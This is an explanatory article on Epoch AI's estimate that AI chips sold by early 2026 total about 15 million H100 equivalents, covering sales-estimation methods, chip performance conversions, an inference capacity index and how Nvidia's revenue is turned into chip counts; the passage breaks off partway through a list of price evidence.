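# Epoch AI's estimate of global AI compute at 15 million H100 equivalents

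## What Epoch AI published in January 2026

On 8 January 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a database of AI chip sales and estimated that all the AI chips sold so far have the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models in data centers. "Compute" means the computing power of these chips or the work done with it. Epoch AI measures compute in units of the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. One H100 equivalent (H100e) is computing power equal to one H100's peak rate of 8-bit operations.

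Epoch AI is a nonprofit. According to its *Making sense of AI*, it grew out of a group of volunteers who began collecting data on machine learning models in 2021 and founded the organization after the success of their 2022 paper on trends in training compute. It keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centers, tests new models, and does commissioned work for companies and governments. Most of its money comes from donors. The largest gift listed in its *Funders* is $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, in October 2026. Epoch counts chips to understand the progress and effects of AI, and says it does not aim to do industry or financial analysis. This helps explain why its headline figure is an amount of computing power rather than market share, which a stock analyst might have led with.

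### AI chips and why their number matters

Training or running an AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. AI chips do many of these at once, so they finish far sooner than an ordinary processor. Nvidia calls its AI chips GPUs because they descend from graphics processors. Google's are called TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia, AMD's Instinct, and Huawei's Ascend. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated on 18 November 2026, lists the H100's release price in 2022 as $34,000 and the power draw of a single AI chip at full load as around 1,000 watts. Companies run thousands of these chips together in one data center.

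Most of these companies design their chips and hire TSMC in Taiwan to make them. TSMC joins each processor to fast memory from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron. This division of labor helps outsiders count chips, because the companies pay one another at several stages and some of them publish accounts. For example, Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, which reports its AI chip revenue to investors.

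Training runs that use more compute have consistently produced better models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020. In *How AI Chips Are Made*, Grunewald and Phenicie cite an Epoch analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to more chips, 33% to longer training and 27% to better chips. Simply counting chips would miss the gains from better ones, so an estimate of the world's compute has to weight each chip by its speed.

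Research and running finished models for users also take compute. Media reports summarized in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) indicate that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 compute on experiments, and less on final training runs and serving customers. All these uses draw on the same supply of chips, which limits what the industry as a whole can do at any one time.

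### The release and its four findings

The database covered five makers at launch: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It breaks their sales down by chip model and by quarter, and attaches to each batch an estimate of its computing power, cost and power draw. Epoch built the estimates from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and press reports. The announcement, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, led with these findings:

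- The chips sold so far had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100e.
- Nvidia's Blackwell generation had largely displaced the H100 and its successor the H200, and one Blackwell chip, the B300, made up most of the compute that Nvidia was selling.
- Buyers were spending tens of billions of dollars a quarter on chips, before the cost of networking and data center construction.
- All the chips together would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City, before counting the overheads of servers and buildings.

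The Decoder's report on the release, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), describes the B300 as leading in revenue, which is a different measure from compute.

The 15 million figure covers five chip makers, which Epoch AI judges to account for the large majority of the market. Epoch AI later added a sixth, the Chinese company Cambricon. In the version of the data Epoch AI generated in late January 2026, records begin in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the other three. Nvidia's records stop on 26 October 2025, the end of its last reported quarter, so the January total omits about two months of sales by the largest seller. Epoch AI later estimated sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e.

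### Why the total is an estimate

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that chipmakers do not disclose exact sales for most chips and most periods. Nvidia comes closest, since it reports its AI computing revenue every quarter and its chief executive has given rounded totals for two generations of chips. Google does not publish its TPU volumes. AMD reports one figure for its whole data center business, which includes both AI chips and ordinary server processors. For Huawei, Epoch relies on outside analysts. Estimates of 2024 shipments of Huawei's main chip, the Ascend 910B, ranged from 200,000 in the *Financial Times* to 450,000 at the research firms SemiAnalysis and Bernstein.

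Epoch AI gives most of its figures with a 90% confidence interval, a range that it thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. In most of these intervals, the top is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, where revenue and the chief executive's totals can be checked against each other, and at launch it was least confident about Amazon. Nvidia is also the largest maker, so an error in its estimate would affect the total most.

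On 29 January 2026, three weeks after the release, You and colleagues raised their estimate of the compute in Google's TPUs by 36%, after experts advised them that Google had switched to newer models faster than they had assumed. Their estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only about 5%. Because Epoch has kept revising its estimates, a figure from the sales database means little without the date of its version. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives 24 November 2026 as the date of the latest update.

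### Stock and quarterly sales

The headline figure of 15 million H100e is a stock, meaning all the compute sold up to a certain date. Quarterly sales are what buyers add to that stock in three months.

| Quarter | Sold in the quarter (H100e) | Stock at the end (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Second | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Third | 4,000 | 20,000 |

Sales double in the second quarter, while the stock grows by 33%. In the third quarter sales are flat, but the stock still grows by 25%. Someone who reads that "AI compute doubled" therefore needs to know whether the claim refers to sales or to the stock.

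In the late January version of Epoch AI's data, sales for the third quarter of 2025 add up to about 3.9 million H100e, nearly 25% of everything sold up to the end of that September. Epoch wrote beside the data that "total available computing capacity" had grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, but it had fitted that trend to quarterly sales rather than to the cumulative total.

The number of chips sold is also larger than the number in use, because buyers need time to install them. If installation takes one quarter, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation by then. The database also does not subtract chips that have worn out or gone out of use. Epoch AI argues that this hardly matters while sales grow so fast, because the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted forever. The argument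 is sound as long as growth continues, but if sales leveled off, retired chips would make up a larger share of the count each year.

### The Nvidia-only estimate of February 2025

Eleven months earlier, in February 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that installed Nvidia chips alone provided about 4 million H100e of compute. It also found that this total had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019, doubling every 10 months. Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, accounted for 77% of the total.

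Epoch started with a list of known AI computing clusters, including the chips in each and the date it began operating. It multiplied the chip counts by estimated prices to calculate spending on these clusters in each quarter. To estimate total spending, it took Nvidia's reported data center revenue, subtracted a fifth for networking equipment, and shifted the rest three months later to allow for installation. The known clusters accounted for only about 20% of that total. Epoch scaled up the chip counts to fill the gap, assuming that the unknown clusters had the same mix of chips. It then subtracted the chips that would have failed by then, based on an average life of five years.

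The estimate depends mostly on the assumption about the chip mix, which covers four fifths of the chips. To test it, Epoch AI dropped the largest cluster in every quarter and ran the calculation again. The total stayed the same and the growth rate barely changed, at 2.4 times a year. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on any single cluster, but the unlisted clusters as a group could still have held older or cheaper chips than the ones that made the news.

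The 4 million and 15 million figures count different things, so the increase between them should not be read as a year's growth. The first covers one maker's installed chips, after subtracting failures, and measures compute in 16-bit operations. The second covers all chips sold by five makers, without deductions, and measures compute in 8-bit operations.

The largest gap in Epoch AI's early estimate was that it left out chips not made by Nvidia. Epoch AI warned at the time that Google's TPUs might provide about as much computing power as all of Nvidia's chips. The 2026 database counts those other chips, and the guess about TPUs turned out too high. The late January version attributes over 60% of the total to Nvidia, leaving less than 40% for Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei combined. Epoch AI also now divides Nvidia's revenue between chip models based mainly on what Nvidia tells investors about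 each quarter, so the split no longer depends on which data centers are publicly known. Anyone can download the resulting table, which has a row for each chip in each quarter, whereas the earlier work gave one running total for each generation.

### The order of work

An estimate of this kind goes through five steps. Two invented makers, A and B, are enough to show them.

1. Choose a unit. Chips differ so much in speed that their numbers cannot simply go into one sum. Here the unit is the H100e.
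2. Count each maker's chips. A reports $2.5 billion of chip revenue, and press reports put its average price at $25,000, so it has sold about 100,000 chips. B publishes nothing, but analysts agree on roughly 200,000.
3. Convert the counts. A's chip is as fast as an H100, which makes 100,000 H100e. B's chip is half as fast, so its 200,000 chips also come to 100,000 H100e.
4. Add the makers together, which gives 200,000 H100e.
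5. Check the result against evidence that played no part in the count.

Suppose A's chief executive then mentions at a conference that the company has shipped 120,000 chips. Either the average price was closer to $21,000 than $25,000, or the revenue figure left out some sales. The estimator has to decide which is more likely and go back to the second step. B's count relies on the analysts alone, so that half of the total can't be checked until an independent figure for B is available.

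## Converting different chips into H100 equivalents

The H100 equivalent works as an exchange rate between chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the page that presents the database, calculates it from the chips' specification sheets:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Google rates its TPU v7 at 4,614 trillion, about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPU v7s count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

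### Number formats and dense ratings

Computers store numbers as strings of bits, each a 0 or a 1. Eight bits can represent 256 values, and sixteen bits can represent 65,536. Longer formats are more precise, but they use more memory and need larger circuits to multiply. AI models work fairly well with coarse numbers, because each result is a sum of thousands of products whose rounding errors partly cancel. Epoch AI notes in the documentation for its database of over 180 AI chips that developers have moved to shorter formats over time as chipmakers built hardware for them. On most chips, halving the number of bits doubles the number of operations per second.

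Two 8-bit formats are common. INT8 stores evenly spaced whole numbers. FP8 uses some of its bits for an exponent, as in scientific notation, so it covers a much wider range with uneven gaps between values. The formula accepts either format, so it also works for older chips such as Nvidia's A100 from 2020, which supports INT8 but not FP8.

The formula uses a chip's dense rate, which assumes that the chip performs every multiplication. Nvidia's recent AI chips can skip half of the multiplications when two of every four numbers in a block are zero, which doubles their rated speed. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives this "sparse" rate as 3,958 trillion operations per second. Few developers prune their models to fit the pattern, so the dense rate is closer to what they can use. The two rates are easy to confuse, and dividing a Blackwell chip's sparse rate by an H100's dense rate gives about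 5 instead of 2.5.

Epoch chose 8-bit operations because it understands that major AI labs now widely use 8-bit formats for both training and inference (running a finished model). It chose the H100 as the unit because a familiar chip is easier to grasp than a rate. The January 2026 total of 15 million H100e, for example, is about 30 sextillion (3 × 10²²) operations per second.

An Epoch AI estimate of how much compute each large technology company owns used 16-bit operations instead of 8-bit operations, as did the February 2025 estimate of Nvidia's chips. For most chips this makes no difference, because both they and the H100 run half as fast in 16-bit as in 8-bit. But Google rates its TPU v4 at 275 trillion operations per second in both formats, so it is worth 0.28 of an H100 on a 16-bit basis and 0.14 on an 8-bit basis.

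### Ratios for nine chips

The rates below come from the makers' specification sheets, except for the two Chinese chips, whose makers publish less.

| Chip | Peak dense 8-bit rate (trillion operations per second) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 alone, 5,000 in a GB200 system | 2.3 or 2.5 |
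| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 alone, 5,000 in a GB300 system | 2.3 or 2.5 |
| Google TPU v7 | 4,614 | 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 | 0.66 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,500 to 1,600 (assumed) | 0.76 to 0.81 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 512 (press report) | 0.26 |

The B200 and B300 have the same 8-bit rate, so each counts as the same number of H100e, even though the B300 is better in other ways. Both run about 10% faster in GB200 and GB300 systems, which combine two GPUs with an Nvidia CPU. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the higher rating to all Blackwell chips because most ship in these systems. If standalone chips or the weaker B100 make up a large part of sales, this overstates the compute per chip.

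The H20 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export controls on China. Total processing performance, the measure used in the export rules, provides a check on the H20's entry in the table. It is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The brokerage Bernstein lists the H20 at 2,368, and dividing that by 8 bits gives the 296 in the table.

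Huawei has not published an 8-bit rate for the Ascend 910C. Epoch assumes it is about twice the 16-bit rate, which sources put at 780 to 800 trillion operations per second. The choice of source matters more for the Siyuan 590. Epoch uses a press report of 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 0.26 H100e. Bernstein's processing score of 4,493 would give 0.28. A slide attributed to a Cambricon co-founder lists 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 0.35 when compared with the H100's 16-bit rate. The highest of these ratios is about a third above the lowest.

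### A conversion in full

Suppose a cloud company buys 10,000 GB300 NVL72 racks, each of which holds 72 B300 chips.

1. Count the chips. 10,000 racks × 72 chips = 720,000 chips.
2. Look up the dense 8-bit rate. In a GB300 system it is 5,000 trillion operations per second.
3. Divide by the H100's rate. 5,000 ÷ 1,979 = 2.53.
4. Multiply. 720,000 × 2.53 = about 1.82 million H100e.

With the standalone rating of 4,500 trillion, the same order would come to 1.64 million H100 equivalents. Counting the chips, the first step, can introduce a larger error. Each B300 contains two pieces of silicon in one package, and Nvidia has sometimes counted the pieces as separate GPUs. The rate of 5,000 trillion is for the whole package, so multiplying it by the number of pieces would double the answer to 3.6 million.

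### How the number format changes the B300's ratio

Nvidia designed its Blackwell chips to also compute with 4-bit numbers. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so it has to convert these numbers to a longer format and runs no faster than it does with 8-bit numbers.

| Format | H100 (trillion operations per second) | B300 in a GB300 system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 2,500 | 2.5 |
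| 8-bit | 1,979 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| 4-bit | 1,979 (at 8-bit speed) | 15,000 | 7.6 |

On a 4-bit basis, the 720,000-chip order would count as about 5.5 million H100e instead of 1.82 million. The gap between the B300 and the B200 would also widen. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, or 4.5 times the H100.

Both 4-bit and 8-bit performance are valid bases for the conversion. A company that runs its models in 4 bits gets the larger benefit from Blackwell chips, while one that trains in 8 or 16 bits does not. Epoch's 8-bit conversion therefore underestimates what Blackwell chips add for users of 4-bit models, and the gap grows as those chips make up more of the total.

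### What a peak rate leaves out

Epoch calls H100e an imperfect proxy because a chip's real performance can differ from its specifications. No chip runs at its peak rate for long. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on up to 16,000 H100s, it reported using 38% to 43% of their peak 16-bit speed. Such shortfalls distort the conversion because chips differ in how much of their peak speed a given task can use. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, the shortfall would cancel out when dividing a chip's speed by the H100's.

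In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared eight kinds of AI hardware. The chip from the startup Groq has a peak rate about a tenth of the H100's, but it carried out some small operations up to 300 times faster because it keeps its data in very fast memory on the processor itself. That memory is small, so a large model has to be spread over many chips, which then spend time exchanging results. Depending on the hardware, holding a 70-billion-parameter model took from 2 to 576 chips. Groq's design was among the best for generating text when they assumed that communication between chips took no time, but not when they included that time.

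A chip's performance also depends on software. Google Cloud warns customers in *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* not to expect a model trained on one chip to perform well on another without further work. Golden and colleagues found that preparing a program for some of the newer chips took up to 5,000 times as long as for GPUs.

Even identical chips can give very different results, depending on the equipment around them. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, which used a server with eight B300s to run coding sessions in which the model often needed to return to earlier text. The server counts as about 18 H100e with or without extra storage, but it produced 3.7 times as much output per hour when it could save its work on that text to shared flash storage as when it had only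 the chips' own memory. WEKA sells data storage, so it has an interest in this result.

### Why memory often limits text generation

Language models generate text one token, or short piece of text, at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read from memory the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. For example, a single H100 running a model with 70 billion weights, stored in 8 bits each, has to read 70 gigabytes for each new token.

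- The weights take up 70 gigabytes (GB). SemiAnalysis lists the H100's memory speed as 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading them takes about 21 milliseconds.
- The chip multiplies and adds once for each weight, which makes 140 billion operations. At 1,979 trillion operations per second, these take about 0.07 milliseconds.

Reading the weights takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic, so a chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would generate output at practically the same pace. *AI Hardware Memory Systems SRAM vs DRAM Inference Architecture*, a blog post by the engineer manishklach, similarly reports that 99% of each step is spent waiting for memory.

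A chip can process all the tokens in a user's prompt together, so it loads each weight from memory once and uses it many times. Golden and colleagues therefore treat this stage as limited by arithmetic, and the generation of new tokens as limited by memory speed.

Operators can make generation more efficient by serving many users at once, because the chip then produces a token for each user every time it reads the weights. In the example, about 300 simultaneous users would keep the arithmetic circuits fully busy. But the chip also has to store and reread a record of each conversation, called the key-value cache. In Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model of this size, the cache takes about 164 kilobytes per token in 8-bit form, so a 20,000-token conversation fills 3.3 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, which leaves room for three such conversations once the weights are loaded.

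Nvidia's H200 shows how much difference memory makes. It has the same processor as the H100 and counts as 1 H100e, but it has 141 GB of memory, which runs at 4.8 terabytes per second. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing, puts the H200's output on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 1.9 times the H100's in the best case. The H200's memory is only 1.4 times as fast, so its extra capacity probably accounts for much of the rest of the gain, since it leaves room for about 21 of the conversations in the example instead of three.

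### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a second measure, the Inference Performance Index, to deal with this problem. The index takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Epoch introduced it because improvements in inference can be much larger than the increase in operations per second suggests, according to its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

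The index measures capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task, such as fixing a program, by itself over many steps. Each step adds to the text the model must keep track of, so this work needs a lot of memory. Epoch models how much of the same work each chip could handle and expresses the result in GB300 units, where one unit is a B300 in a GB300 system. Nexithon Technologies explains that this involves three quantities: the number of requests each chip serves at once, the tokens per second each request receives, and the total tokens per second each chip produces. Serving more requests at once raises the total but slows each one down.

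Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the H100's capacity for agentic inference, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's. It also reports that a GB300 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an ordinary server, although both use the same type of processor. Together, these two capacity ratios imply the following scores.

| Chip and system | Index (GB300 = 1) | Agentic capacity (H100 = 1) | 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) |
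|---|---|---|---|
| B300 in a GB300 NVL72 rack | 1 | 25 | 2.5 |
| B300 in an eight-chip server | about 0.53 | about 13 | 2.3 |
| H100 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |

The two B300 systems differ mainly in how many chips they link with fast connections. The ordinary server links eight, and the rack links 72. Nvidia says the rack's connections let all 72 chips quickly share weights, conversation records and intermediate results.

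The factor of 25 is much larger than the improvement in any single specification. Memory is 2.4 times as fast as the H100's and about 3.5 times as large, and 4-bit arithmetic is 7.6 times as fast. An invented example shows how modest improvements can combine into a much larger one. Suppose a model has 500 billion 8-bit weights, each conversation record takes 3.3 GB, and communication between chips takes no time. If the operator promises every user 50 tokens per second, each chip has 20 milliseconds per token to read its share of the weights and the records of all the conversations assigned to it.

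| System | Memory each chip can read in 20 ms | Its share of the weights | Left for conversations | Conversations per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, groups of 8 | 67 GB | 62.5 GB | 4.5 GB | 1.4 |
| B300, groups of 8 | 160 GB | 62.5 GB | 97.5 GB | 30 |
| B300, groups of 72 | 160 GB | 7 GB | 153 GB | 46 |

The H100s spend nearly all of their time reading weights, which leaves little for serving users. The B300's memory is only 2.4 times as fast, but after reading the same weights, the B300 has over 20 times as much time left. Larger groups help further because each chip holds a smaller share of the weights. In this case, a B300 in a large group can serve 34 times as many conversations as an H100.

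The ratio of 34 depends heavily on the speed the operator promises. At 25 tokens per second, the H100s would be limited by memory size rather than time. Each could then serve about 5 conversations and each B300 in the large group about 83, so the ratio would fall to 16. The figure of 25 for the GB300 likewise depends on the kind of work as well as the chip, so it would be a mistake to apply it to training, short chats or a small model that fits easily on one H100.

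A system's total inference output can vary widely with the number of requests it handles at once, so an inference score means little without the speed that each user gets. Nexithon Technologies cites results that the industry group MLCommons published on 23 November 2026 for Vera Rubin NVL72, the Nvidia system that follows Blackwell. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, but each user received only 32 per second and often waited several seconds for the first token. With five requests, each user received 161 tokens per second, but the total was 804, about 60 times lower.

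A test by the firm Artificial Analysis provides one rough check on the GB300 result. It measured how many AI agents different systems can run, and Nvidia says the GB300 NVL72 ran up to 20 times as many per megawatt as the Hopper generation. A GB300 uses more power than an H100, so in that best case its advantage per chip would be more than 20 times. The figure comes from the seller and covers different tasks from Epoch's, but it makes a gain of tens of times more believable than the 2.5 times that 8-bit speed would suggest.

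The index is less transparent than an H100e ratio, which anyone can calculate from two specification sheets. A modeled score also depends on assumptions about the AI model, the length of its tasks and the speed users expect. As those change, the chips' relative scores will change too, even if the chips stay the same.

### Inference capacity grew faster than compute

Li combined the index with Epoch's chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (18 November 2026). Li found that agentic inference capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. The average H100e could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agentic work at the end of the year as at the start.

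The method replaces each chip's 8-bit ratio with its score for agentic work. Both calculations use the same number of chips sold, so the difference comes from the changing mix of chips. For example, a small hypothetical fleet starts with 60 H100s and 16 GB300s, and its owner adds 64 GB300s over the year.

| | Start of year | End of year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit compute, at 2.5 per GB300 | 100 | 260 | 2.6× |
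| Agentic capacity, at 25 per GB300 | 460 | 2,060 | 4.5× |

The result is close to Epoch's, although the real calculation covers many more kinds of chip. It also suggests that the gap is partly temporary. Once the fleet is nearly all GB300s, adding more of them raises both measures by the same proportion. Agentic capacity will keep growing faster only if each new generation improves memory and links more than 8-bit speed.

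The growth factor of 4.6 is uncertain because both the sales estimates and the index are uncertain. If a GB300's true advantage over an H100 were 15-fold instead of 25-fold, the hypothetical fleet's agentic capacity would grow by a factor of 4.2 instead of 4.6. Growth is much less sensitive to the index than a comparison of two chips is, because GB300s already provide most of the fleet's agentic capacity at the start.

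### When to use H100 equivalents

H100e works best for training, where chips process large amounts of text at a time and arithmetic speed matters most. It also converts easily into total operations, which researchers use to describe the size of a training run. If a developer uses 100,000 H100e for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, the total is 100,000 × 1,979 trillion operations per second × 40% × 7.8 million seconds, or about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. The 40% is a separate assumption, because H100e doesn't measure how efficiently a developer uses its chips.

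H100 equivalents are also suitable for comparing chips across several years and many makers, as in Epoch's world total. An error in one chip's ratio affects only that chip's contribution to the total, and the ratios for most of the large sellers are based on published figures.

H100e can be a misleading measure of how many users or agents a group of chips can serve. The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, but it has 96 GB of memory running at 4 terabytes per second, more and faster than the H100's, so it can often generate text for at least as many users. Someone who counted a million H20s as 150,000 H100e would therefore greatly underestimate how much inference China can run on them. H100e can also overestimate the inference capacity of chips that have fast arithmetic but too little memory or poor links between chips. In these cases, an inference measure such as Epoch's index is better, provided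 that its workload resembles the one in question.

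## Estimating how many AI chips Nvidia has sold

Nvidia reports what it earns from AI computing but not how many chips it sells each quarter, so Epoch AI works back from the money to the chips:

Chips sold = compute revenue × hardware's share of it × the chip model's share of hardware revenue ÷ average selling price

The average selling price is what Nvidia receives per chip, averaged over all its buyers. The calculation has four steps:

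1. Take the compute revenue that Nvidia reports for its data center business.
2. Remove income from software and cloud services.
3. Divide the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about each quarter.
4. Divide each model's revenue by its average selling price.

Most of the uncertainty is in the last step, because the prices come from journalists and analysts rather than Nvidia's accounts. If the assumed price is 10% too high, the count is 9% too low.

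The count covers Nvidia's main data center chips and leaves out gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars. It also treats sales of the L40, a cheaper data center GPU, as zero, because little is known about them.

### Compute revenue up to October 2026

Nvidia's data center business sells computing hardware and the networking equipment that connects it, such as cables and switches. Only the compute revenue is useful for counting chips. Software and rented computing made up about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion in compute revenue in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95% to 99% of compute revenue. Excluding the rental income leaves out few chips, because Nvidia mostly rents out chips that it has already sold to cloud companies and leased back.

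Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its fiscal year 2025 is mostly calendar 2024.

| Period | Data center revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to January 2023 (fiscal 2023) | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| February 2023 to January 2024 (fiscal 2024) | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| February 2024 to January 2025 (fiscal 2025) | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
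| February to October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | about $62 billion | about $51 billion |
| February to April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $60.4 billion |
| May to July 2026 | $89.0 billion | about $71.5 billion |
| August to October 2026 | $107.6 billion | about $86 billion |

The first four rows come from Epoch's model. Nvidia gave no separate networking figure for 2022, so the $11.3 billion for compute is an assumed 75% of the total. The later rows are partly inferred, because Nvidia has changed what it reports. In May 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced quarterly compute revenue of $60.4 billion, up 18% from the previous quarter, which implies about $51 billion for November to January. It also announced that it would divide data center revenue by type of customer instead of into compute and networking.

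The split between compute and networking revenue can still be calculated for May to July. In the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia's finance chief said that networking revenue had grown 18% from the previous quarter. Growth of 18% from $14.8 billion gives about $17.5 billion, which leaves about $71.5 billion of the $89.0 billion for compute.

The figure for August to October 2026 is less certain because the reported revenue doesn't separate chips from cables. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion, which secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) splits into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion from other customers. Compute made up about 80% of data center revenue in each of the two previous quarters. The same share would give $86 billion in compute revenue, and a share between 78% and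 82% would give $84 billion to $88 billion.

On these figures, Nvidia earned about $270 billion from compute in the year to October 2026, slightly more than it earned from February 2022 to October 2025. Any error in the prices of its newest chips therefore affects the total more than it used to.

To show sales by calendar quarter, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia sells at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. When sales are growing, this places some of them slightly too early, but it doesn't change the cumulative count.

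### What buyers pay for each chip

Nvidia no longer publishes list prices for its main AI chips, and large customers negotiate discounts. Epoch AI collects reported prices and sets a range for each chip. The table gives these ranges as of the 29 January 2026 revision. Each midpoint is the geometric mean of the low and high prices, which is the square root of their product.

| Chip | Price range | Midpoint |
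|---|---|---|
| A100, 2022 and 2023 | $10,000 to $15,000 | $12,200 |
| H100 and H200, 2022 and 2023 | $27,000 to $35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000 to $32,000 | $28,200 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000 to $30,000 | $25,600 |
| H800 | $25,000 to $35,000 | $29,600 |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000 to $15,000 | $12,200 |
| H20, 2025 | $10,000 to $13,000 | $11,400 |
| B200 in a GB200 system | $33,000 to $42,000 | $37,200 |
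| B300 in a GB300 system | $38,000 to $49,000 | $43,200 |

The H800 and the slower H20 are versions of the H100 for the Chinese market. Epoch measures the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with prices drawn from their ranges. The spread of the results gives the 90% confidence interval.

CNBC reported a price of around $10,000 for the A100 in 2023. In 2020, Nvidia listed a server with eight A100s at $199,000, or about $25,000 per GPU, but that price included the rest of the server and did not reflect bulk discounts.

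This part of the model can be checked against its output. In Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, a row of data generated on 28 January 2026 gives 147,645 A100s for the first quarter of 2022, with an interval of 113,423 to 191,482. The row covers only February and March, because Nvidia's fiscal year began on 31 January. At the year's average rate, two months of compute revenue come to $1.88 billion. Subtracting 2.5% for software and cloud income and dividing by $12,200 per chip gives about 150,000 chips, within 2% of Epoch's figure.

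Reported prices for the H100 vary more. CNBC wrote in March 2024 that analysts generally put the price between $25,000 and $40,000, but didn't say whether this was for the GPU alone or included its share of a server. In September 2024 the *Financial Times* quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia had recently cut the price to between $20,000 and $23,000. In 2023 a shortage may have pushed prices up, and there is less evidence about what large customers paid.

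The H200 makes the average price harder to estimate because Nvidia doesn't report its sales separately from the H100's. It has 61 GB more memory than the H100, which costs Nvidia about $1,000 at $10 to $20 per gigabyte. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so production costs are about a quarter of the price, and the extra memory would add about $4,000 to the price if Nvidia kept its usual margin. At least one analyst expected H200s to make up most Hopper sales from the second half of 2024. The H200 is one reason Epoch's midpoint price for 2025 is above the prices reported for the H100.

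The evidence for the H20 is more consistent. Reuters reported $12,000 to $15,000 per card in February 2024. A year later it cited analysts' estimates that Nvidia had shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for over $12 billion, which works out to about $12,000 each.

### Revenue from servers and networking

Some of Nvidia's compute revenue comes from selling whole servers, which contain processors, memory and other parts besides the GPUs. Dividing that revenue by the price of a GPU alone would overestimate the number of chips sold.

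In 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated that an eight-GPU H100 server sold for about $270,000, including $195,000 for the GPUs. The other parts added 38% to the cost of the GPUs. If Nvidia had sold every H100 in such a server, ignoring those parts could have inflated the chip count by up to 38%.

But companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers themselves. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that complete Nvidia servers brought in about 20% of Nvidia's data center revenue. Parts other than GPUs make up 28% of the price of the server above, so they would account for about 5.5% of data center revenue. Epoch uses a looser limit of 10%. It allows for this revenue by making its price ranges wider and somewhat higher, rather than by subtracting it. Higher prices lower the estimated chip count, as subtracting the revenue would.

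The adjustment is larger for Blackwell chips because customers mostly buy them in NVL72 racks. Part of a rack's price covers networking inside the rack, which Nvidia counts as networking revenue. Another part may go to other companies that supply or assemble components. The rack's price per chip is therefore higher than Nvidia's compute revenue per chip.

SemiAnalysis put the price of a GB200 rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 for each of its 72 chips. Networking was 18% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter that Epoch examined. Some of that revenue came from equipment that connects racks to one another, so networking inside the racks should account for roughly 18% of their price at most. Subtracting 18% leaves $36,000 to $40,000 per chip. Epoch settled on $35,000 to $40,000, then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, which it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

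Two other pieces of evidence point to lower prices:

- Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000.
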